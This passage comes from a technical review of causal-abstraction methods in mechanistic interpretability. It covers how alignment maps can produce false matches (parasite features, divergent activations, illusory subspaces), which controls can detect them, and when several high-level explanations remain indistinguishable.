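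The same issue came up earlier with probes, since a powerful enough probe can learn to compute a quantity that the network itself does not compute. To address this, some researchers compared a probe with one trained on arbitrary labels, to measure how much it could memorize. Others plotted accuracy against complexity, or counted the bits needed to describe both the probe and its errors. Sutter and colleagues note that researchers never agreed on a solution for probes, and they leave the choice of map to be decided case by case.

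Different kinds of map can favor different algorithms, which makes it hard in practice to prefer the simplest map that works. In the networks trained in the ordinary way on the And-Or task, And-Or scored higher than And-Or-And under orthogonal maps, particularly in later layers. With one-layer reversible maps, And-Or-And came close to a perfect score even at a width of 4, while And-Or never reached one in the second layer at any width. A researcher would have to decide whether a poor linear fit or a good fit from a small non-linear map is better evidence, and there is no agreed way to weigh the two.

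Using a simple map, such as a linear one, doesn't remove the problem. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) studied it in models of human judgment. The researchers used one neural network to generate artificial answers to questions about which of three objects is the odd one out. They then fitted candidate networks to these answers by linear reweighting and checked whether the network that generated the answers fit best. Even with millions of answers, it did so less than 80% of the time. More flexible fitting improved the predictions but made the candidates harder to tell apart. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that some linear alignment maps can also find spurious causal pathways.

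*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* also requires that its linear maps not lengthen any vector, so they can't amplify a faint trace of a quantity into what looks like a clear signal. This seems sensible, because a trace that is detectable only when amplified may have no effect on the rest of the network.

### The older argument about physical systems

Philosophers encountered the same problem long before it came up for neural networks. In the 1960s, Hilary Putnam and others proposed that a physical system implements a computation if some mapping takes its states to the states of the computation so that the transitions match. Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) later argued that this condition is far too easy to meet. For example, a rock warming in the sun passes through a long series of distinct physical states. If we label the first with the first state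 of a computation, the second with the next, and so on, the rock counts as implementing the computation under this condition.

David Chalmers replied that a computation's states have parts, such as the separate cells of a computer's memory. To implement the computation, a system must have a part corresponding to each of these, and the causal relations between the system's parts must match those in the computation, including in cases that never come up. Labels attached to the history of a rock don't meet this standard, because nothing determines what would have happened if one part had been different.

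The theorem of Sutter and colleagues shows that causal conditions of this kind aren't enough by themselves. Under φ, every variable has its own coordinate, and the network responds correctly when someone changes only one coordinate. But these coordinates are parts of the network only in a weak sense. In the sixteen-state network, each label depends on the state of the entire layer, and changing one label usually moves the layer to an unrelated state. Requiring parts to be individual neurons would exclude these coordinates, but it would also exclude the rotated coordinates in which distributed alignment search found the equality variables.

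Geiger and colleagues make the choice explicit. On their account, a network implements an algorithm relative to a class of permitted maps, and someone who makes the claim has to name the class. They are inclined to accept even an unrestricted class as a minimal notion of implementation, because the map tells an experimenter how to produce any result that the algorithm predicts. What they deny is that every such implementation explains the network's behavior. The control is real, but in the sixteen-state network it isn't worth much, because an experimenter needs the answers in order to build the map. (They also write that even reversible networks could not learn these maps. That happened with the algorithm that copies the first object and in a few of the Pythia tests, but in most of the experiments reversible networks did learn maps with high scores.)

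Researchers want explanations mainly to predict, from a small sample of a network's behavior, what it will do with unfamiliar inputs or after more training. An algorithm helps with this if the network can apply it to new inputs. For example, someone who compares shapes and faces by checking each pair should also be able to do so with arrows in place of faces. Geiger and colleagues expect the right restriction on maps to depend on the kind of system and the kind of task, and they expect that finding it will require knowing how the system learns.

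They give an example that is hard to answer with any reply except the linear one. A circuit for the hierarchical equality task has two intermediate bits. D1 records whether the first pair matches, and D2 is the final answer, computed directly from all four inputs. The output copies D2, so D1 has no effect on it, like X2 in the three-variable network. But D1 and D2 are equal exactly when the second pair matches, so recoding the two bits as "D1" and "whether D1 equals D2" gives the two equality variables of the standard algorithm. Every swap on the recoded bits then gives the output that the algorithm predicts.

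This recoding works for all inputs, so a test on new inputs can't expose it. It takes a single comparison, so a complexity penalty would be small. It also needs no unnatural states, because ordinary inputs produce all four combinations of D1 and D2. A restriction to linear maps rejects it, since no rotation of the two bits makes every swap succeed. A direct intervention also rejects it, because overwriting D1 and leaving D2 alone never changes the circuit's answer, whereas the standard algorithm gives the opposite answer whenever its record of the first pair is wrong.

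## False matches found with linear maps and unnatural activations

Allowing only linear maps rules out the recoded circuit, but other false matches remain. *Parasite Features* reports linear maps under which language models seem to choose a singular or plural verb based on the subject's gender. English has no such rule, and a competent model continues both "the man" and "the woman" with "is".

### How a linear map can connect two unrelated directions

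Suppose a network has two units, G and N, at the position of a sentence's subject. G is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", but nothing later in the network uses it. N is −1 for singular subjects and 1 for plural ones, and the network continues with "are" if N is positive and "is" otherwise. The false claim is that the network has a variable for the subject's gender, and masculine subjects lead to "is" and feminine ones to "are".

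All the test subjects are singular. We choose an alignment map with the coordinates G and N − G, and say that the first one carries the variable. The map is linear, and we can undo it because the two coordinates add up to N. A swap takes G from the source and keeps N − G from the base:

| Base | Source | G after the swap | N − G, kept from the base | N after the swap | Continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
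| man | woman | 1 | 0 | 1 | are |
| woman | man | −1 | −2 | −3 | is |

The claim predicts both results. The map turns a difference in gender into a change in N, although the network never connects the two. An ordinary run on "woman" would refute the claim, since the network continues with "is". But a score that counts only swaps between genders excludes that run.

Informally, a parasite feature is a spurious link between a discriminative direction, which separates inputs by some property, and a steering direction, along which one can push the activations to change the output. In the example these are the directions of G and N. For the formal definition, let *f*(*x*) be 1 if input *x* has the property and 0 if it doesn't, and let *g*(*x*, *v*) be the high-level model's output on *x* when its variable has the value *v*. With activations *h*(*x*) centered on zero, a unit vector *d* is discriminative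 if

$$d\cdot h(x) > \delta_d \ \text{ when } f(x)=1, \qquad d\cdot h(x) < -\delta_d \ \text{ when } f(x)=0$$

for some positive threshold $\delta_d$. A unit vector *s* is a steering direction if the network outputs *g*(*x*, 1) whenever $s\cdot h > \delta_s$ and *g*(*x*, 0) whenever $s\cdot h < -\delta_s$. An alignment map finds a parasite feature if *d* and *s* are causally independent and its swaps use differences along *d* to move the activations along *s*.

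The weak point of this definition is the term "causally independent", which has no formal meaning here. *Parasite Features* gives two signs that properties are independent: they are unrelated in the training data, so a model can perform well without connecting them, or moving along *d* does not shift the decision boundary along *s*. Few people would dispute that gender and verb number are independent, but for other claims, the dispute may be about whether the properties are independent.

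The paper also gives conditions under which a suitable linear map must exist. The directions *d* and *s* must not be parallel, and

$$\frac{\text{gap}}{\text{spread}} > \frac{m+\delta_s}{2\,\delta_d}$$

Here *m* is the largest distance of any activation from zero along *s*, the gap is the smallest distance along *s* between an activation and a threshold, and the spread is the largest difference along *d* between two inputs that agree on the property. The map multiplies the difference along *d* by some factor and adds the result along *s*. Any factor between the two sides of the inequality will do. It is large enough to push every activation past the threshold when base and source differ in the property, and small enough to leave the output alone when they agree. (The theorem concludes that the algorithm is an abstraction of the network. That also requires the network to give the algorithm's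 answers when nobody intervenes, which the gender claim fails.)

A rotation can't amplify in this way, because it reads and writes along the same direction. In the example, it can raise N by at most half the difference in G, from −1 to 0, which is just short of "are". If G were −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman", the same rotation would raise N to 2, and the false claim would pass. *Parasite Features* accordingly proves a stricter theorem for rotations, which requires $\delta_d > m + \delta_s$ and little variation among inputs that agree on the property. (The proof subtracts *s* from *d* to get the swapped direction, which pushes the output to the wrong side. Adding them gives the stated result.)

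### Gender and verb number in language models

The researchers trained maps on Pythia-1b with 400 pairs of sentences and tested them on 50 others, swapping activations at the subject. One kind of map was a pure rotation. The other was a rotation followed by a linear map on only two of the coordinates, which makes it slightly more expressive. The score is the logarithm of the factor by which a swap raises the odds of the intended verb form, so 0 means no effect. In Pythia-1b, rotations had some effect and the more expressive maps a stronger one. The best scores in two other models were:

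| Model | Rotation | Rotation plus linear map |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-medium | 2.53 (odds up about 13 times) | 2.46 (about 12 times) |
| Qwen2-1.5b | 2.03 (about 8 times) | 2.83 (about 17 times) |

The more expressive map scored higher in 26 of Qwen's 28 layers, but the rotation scored higher in 20 of GPT2-medium's 24. Since every rotation also belongs to the more expressive class, that class's lower scores in GPT2-medium must be due to the training and not to a limit of the maps. A rotation alone was enough to find a feature that shouldn't exist, but the effect is smaller than that of a real feature. For ordinary subject-verb number agreement, the best score in Pythia-1b was 4.3, a roughly 74-fold increase in the odds. The odds of "are" can also rise without "are" becoming more likely than "is".

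To see what the map had done in Pythia-1b, the researchers moved activations to points across the plane of the two coordinates. The sentences differed by gender along one diagonal, while the verb form the model produced changed along the perpendicular diagonal. For ordinary number agreement, the sentences already lay in the region that produces their own verb form.

It is more plausible that a model uses the carry variable from the MIB benchmark than that it uses gender to determine verb number. Suppose the base is 27 + 64 = 91, which has a carry, and the source is 18 + 11 = 29, which doesn't. Replacing the base's carry with the source's should change the output from 91 to 81. Rotations fail to do this in Llama-3.1-8B, but the more expressive map succeeds, most clearly in layer 20.

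This result doesn't establish the claim, because the same kind of map also works for false versions of it. The map could make a carry change the answer by any number from 1 to 9 instead of 10, with at least 96.6% accuracy in every case. Deleting the two coordinates from ordinary runs lowered Llama's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random pairs of coordinates left it at 99.12% ± 0.13 points. The two coordinates may therefore contribute slightly, but Llama clearly doesn't depend on them. It might still have a carry variable elsewhere or in a non-linear form.

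### Activations that no input produces

In the example with G and N, swapping "man" into "woman" set N to −3, a value that no input produces. This did no harm, because the network treats all negative values alike. In other cases, a false claim passes only because the swap creates unnatural activations.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* gives an example in which a network decides by the sign of

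$$y = h_1 - h_2 + \tfrac12 h_3 + \tfrac12 h_4$$

On every real input $h_1$ equals $h_2$, so their effects cancel and the other two activations determine *y*. For example, a base input with activations (1, 1, 1, 1) gives *y* = 1, and a source input with (3, 3, −1, −1) gives *y* = −1. Copying only $h_2$ from the source into the base gives (1, 3, 1, 1), and *y* becomes −1. This makes $h_2$ appear to carry the decision, but *y* changes only because the copy makes $h_1$ and $h_2$ differ, which no real input does. The researchers think such exact cancellation is unlikely in practice. In their other main example, adding the average difference between two classes to an input activates a unit that is inactive on every natural input, and this unit alone produces the expected answer.

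The researchers call the departure from natural activations divergence, and it is hard to avoid. If the natural activations fill a disk of radius *r*, swapping one coordinate between (*r*, 0) and (0, *r*) can produce (*r*, *r*), which lies outside the disk. Among convex shapes, only boxes aligned with the swapped coordinates never produce such outside points. The researchers measured divergence mainly by the Earth Mover's (Wasserstein) distance between natural and altered activations, using the distance between two sets of natural activations as a baseline. All three methods they examined exceeded this baseline: adding an average difference, rebuilding activations with a sparse autoencoder (a network that describes activations by a few active features), and Boundless DAS, which Wu and colleagues applied to Alpaca.

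Whether divergence matters depends on the claim. A change *v* is harmless to a claim about the network's output if the rest of the network, ψ, ignores it:

$$\psi(h+v) = \psi(h) \quad \text{for every natural activation } h \text{ under study}$$

The same change may still affect a layer in between and so mislead someone making a claim about that layer. It may also be harmless in one context but not in another, and testing every context is usually impossible. The researchers add a context signal and a third class to the network with the silent unit. The same intervention then gives the expected class when the signal is weak and the third class when it is stronger.

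Their correction adds a penalty when training the alignment map. For each swap, one averages the activations from natural inputs that have the variable values the swapped activations are supposed to have. The penalty grows with the distance and the angle between this average and the result of the swap. On the price task from the Alpaca study, a small penalty reduced the Earth Mover's Distance without lowering IIA.

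They also tested a version of the penalty that applies only to the coordinates assigned to high-level variables and replaces the usual training objective. On artificial data with ten classes, it reduced the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, while IIA stayed above 0.99. Maps trained this way on one group of classes also worked better on another. These results are encouraging, but the penalty doesn't distinguish harmless from harmful divergence, and the researchers don't claim that it removes every hidden pathway.

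Requiring natural activations would not help much against parasite features either. When we swapped "woman" into "man", G and N both became 1, the values that "women" would produce, so a swap can create entirely natural activations and still support a false claim.

### The dispute over illusory subspaces

The argument about such matches predates both studies. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built a toy network with hidden units $h_1 = x$, $h_2 = 0$ and $h_3 = x$, and output $2h_2 + h_3$. The first unit is disconnected because the output doesn't depend on it, and the second is dormant because it could change the output but never varies. Swapping activations along the direction halfway between these two units nevertheless produces exactly the source input's output. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 3, the hidden state changes from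 (1, 0, 1) to (2, 1, 1), and the output changes from 1 to 3.

The researchers found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification. The paired texts differed only in the order of two names, and each swap was meant to make the model choose the wrong name. They measured how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name, where a 100% reduction meant no preference remained. They compared a feed-forward layer, which processes each word's activations separately, with the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

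| What the swap replaces | Feed-forward layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole state | −8% | 123.6% |
| A direction learned by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the feed-forward layer, most of the effect came from a part of the direction that can't influence the output by itself, and copying the whole layer had no such effect. An earlier study had also found that this layer contributes little to the task. Makelov and colleagues concluded that this direction was an illusion and that the one in the residual stream was genuine. They tested on new names and sentence templates, so overfitting doesn't explain the difference. They also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the feed-forward layer's weights with random numbers. IIA would hardly have revealed the illusion, because only 4.2% of the swaps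 in the feed-forward layer changed the model's answer.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues disputed this reading in a 2024 reply. According to *Parasite Features*, they argued that a genuine representation need not be orthogonal to the directions that later layers ignore, so an intervention that partly uses ignored directions is not illusory for that reason alone. The toy network partly supports this argument. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating its hidden layer makes the "illusory" direction play the part of $h_3$, so which direction counts as illusory there depends on the choice of coordinates. They reply that in GPT-2 a similar change of coordinates would have to mix different components of the model.

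The argument from parasite features against such directions doesn't depend on the network ignoring any direction. The network may use the discriminative direction for something else, as it uses gender to choose between "he" and "she". The match is false because the network doesn't use gender to choose the verb. The objection in the 2024 reply doesn't apply to this argument, though it still applies to calling a direction illusory merely because later layers ignore part of it.

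Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, examine another result in the table, that both learned directions have a larger effect than the whole state containing them. They prove that when one splits a state into perpendicular parts, the effects of swapping the parts add up, at least approximately, to the effect of swapping the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output in the opposite direction. In the example with G and N, swapping "woman" into "man" along the direction halfway between the two units raises N by 1. Swapping the remaining direction lowers N by 1, and swapping both leaves N unchanged.

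Training favors such parts if it keeps rewarding a larger effect. In six small language models, DAS with its usual objective had a significantly larger effect than the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 places. Just before the output, its typical effect was 1.6 to 3 times that of the whole state, depending on the model. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained it to match the whole state's effect, the difference was typically within about 3%. This suggests that much of the excess comes from the training objective rather than the network.

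But an excess doesn't settle whether a direction is genuine. The direction in the residual stream also has one, while the illusory direction in the toy network has none, because its effect is the same as the whole state's. The result in the feed-forward layer is more informative, because there a part has a substantial effect in the intended direction and the whole has none.

### Controls and what they cost

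Familiar baselines, such as training on arbitrary labels or testing an untrained network, don't show how much of an effect at a particular place the trained network itself produces. Several other controls are more specific:

| Control | Sign of a spurious pathway | Cost | Limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the whole state at the same place | The learned part has an effect and the whole state has none | At most five runs with a swap per test pair, and no training | Can't isolate one variable if the inputs differ in others |
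| Remove the disconnected part of the direction | Most of the effect disappears | One more swap per test pair | Requires knowing what later components read |
| Delete the direction from ordinary runs | The network does the task as well as before | One pass through the test set, plus about ten with random directions | Other components may compensate |
| Train the same kind of map on false claims | The false claims score about as well | One training run per false claim | Someone has to think of suitable false claims |
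| Test the unnatural part of the swapped activations | Adding it to natural activations changes the output | A search for similar natural activations and many partial runs | Misses false matches that create natural activations |

The easiest first test is to copy the whole state. It immediately shows that the gender claim is false, because giving "man" the whole state of "woman" leaves the verb as "is". A position may affect the output only in combination with another, so Tanyel and Ayvaz also copy its state together with that of one other position in the same layer and keep the larger effect. They recommend repeating the learned swap with the network's attention patterns held fixed. This removed 58% of the excess across their six models, so much of it came from the swap changing how much later words drew on the altered position.

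This control doesn't help with the carry, because copying the whole state replaces the digits too. Copying it from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should give 29, whereas changing only the carry would give 81. Testing false claims is more useful for the carry but takes longer. Training one map for one layer of Llama-3.1-8B took 95 minutes on a single graphics processor, so testing all nine false versions of the carry takes about 14 hours per layer. The gender experiment took two minutes per layer in the much smaller Pythia-1b.

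The disconnected part is easy to remove in a feed-forward layer, because a single matrix takes the hidden units as input and linear algebra can identify the directions that don't affect its output. In the residual stream, Makelov and colleagues found no direction that leaves all later components unaffected. They had to use the three attention heads that earlier work had identified as important for the task, so the control took little computing time but required much of the mechanism to be known already.

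## What can still be claimed when several models fit

Several high-level models may still pass these controls. How much this matters depends on how the models differ. Some differences are only notational, while others mean that the researcher can make claims only about the network's outputs.

### Four kinds of multiplicity

Some models are relabeled versions of one another. In the small XOR networks, negating the intermediate values of one passing formula gave another. Using 1 to mean "the inputs match" makes the same claim as using 0, and no experiment could favor either. Relabeling is harmless if it treats each variable separately, but recoding several variables together can change which computation the model describes.

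Other models are coarser and finer versions of the same account, such as the two boundary algorithms that did well on Alpaca, which can both be true. A coarse model misleads only if it implies a computation that a finer one rules out. The model with an entailment variable was misleading in this way for BERT. Its predictions were right, but BERT had apparently stored only the two words and not yet computed their relation.

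Models can also fit equally well because nobody has run the test that would distinguish them. For example, two interpretations of one XOR circuit differed on whether the output unit used Q. An experimenter could settle this by overwriting Q. Until someone does, claiming that the circuit implements one interpretation rather than the other goes beyond the evidence, though the claim may be correct.

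The most damaging case is when incompatible models all agree with the network under every permitted intervention. The And-Or and And-Or-And algorithms came very close to this under reversible alignment maps. More swaps of the same kind would not distinguish such models. The researcher has to either justify a narrower class of maps, which may distinguish them, or make a weaker claim.

### Two inputs that are always equal

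Whether further testing can distinguish between models that fit equally well depends on the permitted inputs and interventions. Suppose a network has two inputs, X1 and X2, a hidden unit H that copies X1, and an output that copies H. Only the input pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) occur. In the high-level model, a variable Z determines a second variable, which determines the output. H carries the second variable, and two rival claims are that X1 carries Z and that X2 carries Z.

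The rival claim is clearly wrong, since X2 has no effect on anything. But it passes if the experimenter may only run the two usual inputs and force H:

| Run | Network's output | Prediction if X1 carries Z | Prediction if X2 carries Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Inputs (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Inputs (0, 0), H forced to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Inputs (1, 1), H forced to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
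| Inputs (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The new input (1, 0) separates the two claims at once.

A researcher could defend the rival claim by limiting it to inputs where X1 equals X2, since an explanation only has to hold on a stated range of inputs. Networks often learn mechanisms that work on typical inputs and fail on unusual ones, and an account of the typical case is still useful. The restriction is a fair defense of the claim's predictions, but the claim still gets the mechanism wrong, because X2 has no effect on the output even when the inputs are (0, 0) or (1, 1).

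The complaint against the rival claim is that it misdescribes what the network does on inputs that were available all along, and the failure on (1, 0) results from this. Another reply, that no causal test can guarantee anything about untested inputs, therefore does not address the complaint.

An interchange intervention could expose the error without any new data. If we copy only X2 from (1, 1) into (0, 0), the rival claim predicts an output of 1, but the network outputs 0. Someone might object that this swap creates the input (0, 1), which never occurs. The objection is partly justified, because unnatural combinations can also produce false matches. However, a rule against all of them would make it impossible to tell apart any two quantities that always occur together.

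### Recodings that leave a claim intact

Identifiability results can show that the remaining explanations differ only in harmless ways. Some methods for analyzing activations recover blocks, which are groups of coordinates that jointly encode something, but leave the coordinates within each block undetermined. Two runs may therefore give different coordinates for the same block. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* proves which changes of coordinates are guaranteed to leave a claim about blocks true.

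The theorem assumes that both models are deterministic, that the division into blocks is fixed, and that the high-level model is an exact constructive abstraction with one block for each variable. The interventions force whole blocks to fixed values. A one-to-one recoding *T* then preserves every such abstraction exactly when

$$T = \sigma \circ D$$

where *D* recodes each block separately and σ only rearranges coordinates. Preserving an abstraction means that each high-level variable still has its own group of coordinates, and that forcing the variable still means forcing that group to a fixed value. The researcher also has to keep track of where each block has moved.

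A recoding that mixes blocks can fail on both counts. Suppose the bits X1 and X2 each carry a high-level variable, and we recode them as Y1 = X1 xor X2 and Y2 = X2. "Force X1 to 0" then becomes "copy Y2 into Y1", which doesn't set Y1 to a fixed value. The first high-level variable is now Y1 xor Y2 and the second is carried by Y2, so both depend on Y2. The high-level model is still an exact transformation of the recoded one, but no longer a constructive abstraction of it. Recoding the two bits of the hierarchical equality circuit into the variables of the standard algorithm involves the same kind of mixing, which is a good reason not to treat that recoding as mere relabeling.

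Mixing the blocks doesn't always break the claim under study. For example, four bits could form two blocks, with X1 xor X2 as the first high-level variable and X3 xor X4 as the second. If we replace X1 with X1 xor X3, and X2 with X2 xor X3, the blocks are mixed, but X3 cancels out of the first variable and the abstraction still holds. A recoding outside the theorem's class must break at least one abstraction built on the blocks, but not necessarily the one a researcher cares about.

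The researchers illustrated the theorem with autoencoders, which compress data and then reconstruct it. They trained one reference autoencoder and ten others on artificial data. Each autoencoder had two blocks of two coordinates. They changed a concept by editing its block in the reference network, then translated the edit into the coordinates of the others. Only four of the ten reconstructed the data well enough to be included. In those four, the edits had the intended effect with a normalized error of at most 0.012, compared with about 0.008 for reconstruction alone.

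The conditions were favorable because the networks' structure matched the process that generated the data, and the researchers used the true concept values to identify which block carried which concept. The theorem also assumes the abstraction is correct, so it can show that two descriptions are equivalent but not that they are true.

### Learning the high-level model from data

Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, try to learn the high-level model itself, so that nobody has to propose one. They assume that the low-level variables affect one another only through a smaller number of hidden factors. If a matrix *A* has a 1 wherever one low-level variable directly affects another, the assumption is that

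$$A = Q \diamond R^{\top}$$

where *Q* records which variables feed each factor and *R* records which variables each factor affects. The product has a 1 wherever at least one factor links two variables.

They prove that the model over the factors alone is a uniform transformation of the low-level model, provided that outside noise doesn't enter the factors directly. Uniform transformation is one of the weaker exact criteria. Here, fixing a low-level variable means changing the equation of each factor that depends on it. If a factor depends on two variables and only one is fixed, the factor still responds to the other. The result therefore doesn't show that overwriting a separate group of activations can set a factor to a chosen value.

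Many sets of factors could give the same matrix. To rule this out, Saulus and colleagues require anchors: for each factor, there must be a variable that feeds only that factor and another that only that factor affects. *Q* and *R* are then unique up to the order of the factors. (Learning *A* from data takes further assumptions, such as the absence of hidden common causes.)

The factors' values remain undetermined. Relabeling a factor's values one-to-one changes no low-level prediction if the equations that use the factor undo the relabeling. If each factor is a linear function of the variables that feed it, only its scale and offset are undetermined. Saulus and colleagues point out that linear correlation is therefore a sensible way to compare a learned factor with a hypothesis only if one assumes linear equations.

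In tests on artificial data, the average correlation between learned and true factors was 0.83 when the equations into or out of the factors were linear, and 0.63 when neither were linear. Randomly rotated factors scored about 0.6 to 0.7 in the cases where the researchers report that comparison, which makes the 0.83 less impressive. It is also unclear how well the assumptions fit trained networks. Saulus and colleagues find it plausible that a large network has some neurons that contribute to only one concept. But in a fully connected network, every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next, so the wiring doesn't divide neatly into factors.

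When the assumptions hold, the remaining factor models are all relabeled versions of one another. This doesn't exclude high-level models of a different form.

### Comparing networks without naming their algorithm

Someone who can't tell which algorithm a network uses may still be able to claim that two networks use the same one. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* proposes a method for this called Congruity. The method starts from the idea that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

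The method first creates variants of each network by changing components that play no part in the behavior, so the variants should keep the original's interpretation. It then measures how close two networks are by how well a linear map can turn each one's activations into the other's. If two networks share an interpretation, each should be about as close to the other as to its own variants, and if they don't, each should nearly always be closer to its own variants.

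Each of *n* rounds includes one such comparison for each network. If *s* is the number of comparisons in which a network is at least as close to its own variant, the score is

$$1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|$$

An even split gives *s* = *n* and a score of 1. If a network's own variant always wins, *s* = 2*n* and the score is 0.

The researchers first tested the method on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once. They wrote six algorithms, four that sort the list and two that count, and built 100 networks for each, with varied architectures and weights. Networks with the same algorithm had high scores. Scores averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms but only 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the method may also detect broad similarities.

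They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on indirect object identification, for which earlier studies had found different circuits in the two families. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them, as expected if each family had its own algorithm. However, the families also differ in training data and architecture, which might affect the activations even if the algorithm were the same. Two of the smaller Pythia models had unexpectedly high scores with GPT-2 models, and the researchers are unsure why.

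A third experiment compared GPT-2's ordinary word prediction with a task in which it had to name a word's part of speech. The score over all predicted tokens was 0.48. It was significantly higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, which depend mostly on grammar, but not for articles or prepositions.

The theory behind the method explains when similar activations are good evidence. Let $d_{\text{interp}}$ be the distance between the sets of networks that implement two interpretations, measured by the member of either set that is farthest from the other set. Let $d_{\text{repr}}$ be the difference between the two networks' activations, and let $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ be the largest distances between networks that implement the same interpretation. Under several assumptions about how activations reflect a network's computation,

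$$\frac{d_{\text{repr}} - c}{\ell + 1} \;\le\; d_{\text{interp}} \;\le\; d_{\text{repr}} + \kappa_1 + \kappa_2 + c'$$

Here ℓ limits how much the activations can change when the underlying circuit changes, and *c* and *c′* allow for differences in output and imperfect measurement.

Very different activations therefore imply different interpretations, but similar activations imply similar interpretations only if $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ are small. With unrestricted alignment maps, very different networks can implement the same algorithm, so $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ are large and the upper bound is of little use. Using the method also requires knowing which components are irrelevant. In the comparison of GPT-2 and Pythia, this information came from earlier circuit studies, so the method still relied on some interpretive work even though it did not require naming the algorithm.

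### Claiming only what the passing models share

More generally, Joshi and colleagues want each claim to state what quantity it concerns and which interventions support it. A researcher can then assert whatever is the same in all the explanations that the evidence can't distinguish.

Suppose an autoencoder has one coordinate for speech and another for music. If we mix the two coordinates in any reversible way and adjust the rest of the network to match, the autoencoder can reconstruct the data equally well. The labels "speech" and "music" therefore describe only one of many equally good solutions. The labels would be justified if every good solution kept speech and music apart.

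How much the solutions need to share depends on the purpose. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering a model may require only the right block of coordinates, while editing its knowledge requires the individual ones. It also depends on the available interventions. They give the example of two iron filings, one magnetized and one not, that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. In the puzzle with equal inputs, changing X2 alone similarly distinguishes the solutions.

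Their argument draws on structuralism, the view that science discovers relations and invariants and leaves the nature of the underlying things open. Cartesian and polar coordinates, for example, describe the same geometry. This fits relabeled models very well. In other cases, the common part may omit what a researcher most wants to know:

| Models that pass | What they share | What they leave open |
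|---|---|---|
| A formula and its version with negated values | The whole computation | Only the names of the values |
| The two boundary algorithms for Alpaca | The lower-bound check | Whether the upper-bound check is a separate variable |
| X1 or X2 as the carrier of Z | H determines the output | Which input determines H |
| And-Or and And-Or-And with reversible maps | The answer to every question | Which intermediate results the network uses |

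For the And-Or pair, the researchers can still claim little more than a description of the task, which they knew before they examined the network. Claiming only this is honest, but it doesn't explain the mechanism.

In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. The result depends on how one interprets verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers may use loosely.

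### What counts as an intervention

Whether a model correctly predicts the effect of a change to the network's activations depends on which intervention in the model corresponds to that change. So shared predictions may not be sufficient, even if two models agree about the effect of every possible change.

In the recoded equality circuit, the output copies D2 and ignores D1. The recoded variables are E1, which is the same as D1, and E2, which is 1 if D1 and D2 are equal. The standard algorithm compares E1 with E2. When an experimenter reverses D1 alone, the output doesn't change. A critic would count this as a refutation of the standard algorithm, because reversing only E1 should reverse the answer. A defender could reply that changing D1 also reversed E2, and that the algorithm predicts no change when both are reversed. On the defender's reading, copying D2 and comparing E1 with E2 give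 the same output for every combination of D1 and D2.

*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) uses an imagined dialogue to show where this kind of defense can lead. Sofia is certain that A causes B and predicts that setting B to 5 will leave the distribution of A unchanged. Omar does something that sets B to 5, but A is now always 1. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A as well. Omar tries something else, and when the result matches her prediction, Sofia takes it as confirmation.

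Sofia could have defended her theory in this way even if B caused A. Jørgensen and colleagues call a rule circular if it counts an action as an intervention exactly when the result matches what the model predicts for that intervention. They prove that under such a rule every causal model that fits the undisturbed data is valid. The false claim about X2 in the three-variable network would pass, because whenever forcing X2 gave the wrong frequencies for Y, someone defending the claim could say that the experimenter had also interfered with Y.

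The circular rule is hard to avoid because it follows from four requirements that each look sensible:

- If an action has the same result as an intervention in the model, it counts as that intervention.
- An action can't count as two interventions with different predicted results.
- Whether an action counts as an intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions are on the list.
- An action doesn't count as an intervention if it creates dependencies that the model's causal graph rules out.

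Jørgensen and colleagues prove that any rule meeting all four requirements is circular, at least for actions that have some effect on the modeled variables. To make a model refutable, one has to give up at least one of the requirements. One option is to accept only interventions that set variables independently of their usual causes. Another is to treat an action that changes a variable as an intervention on that variable even if the rest of the prediction fails. A third is to count only the simplest way of carrying out an intervention, so that a study of smoking would exclude participants who took up exercise to offset the harm.

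In the cholesterol example, raising LDL by one unit raises a heart disease score by 2, and raising HDL by one unit lowers it by 1. A model fitted to data collected without interventions predicts that a one-unit rise in total cholesterol raises the score by 0.5. If an experimenter raises only LDL by one unit, the score rises by 2. This refutes the model if the action counts as an intervention on total cholesterol. Under the circular rule, the action doesn't count, because the model's prediction was wrong.

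The non-circular rules have drawbacks. If we treat actions as interventions on single variables, we will reject a correct model whenever an available action changes two variables at once. Identifiability doesn't solve this problem. In one example, two single-variable interventions are enough to identify a model up to order and scale, but a third action changes both variables. The model's predictions fail if that action is treated as an intervention on only one of them.

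Jørgensen and colleagues consider neural networks an exception, because a network is itself a causal model with known connections, and it is clear what it means to overwrite a neuron. We therefore know that the experimenter changed D1 in the equality circuit and left D2 alone, but not which intervention on the standard algorithm this corresponds to. The critic is right if each variable must have its own neurons, but the defender has a case if the claimant may recode the neurons together.

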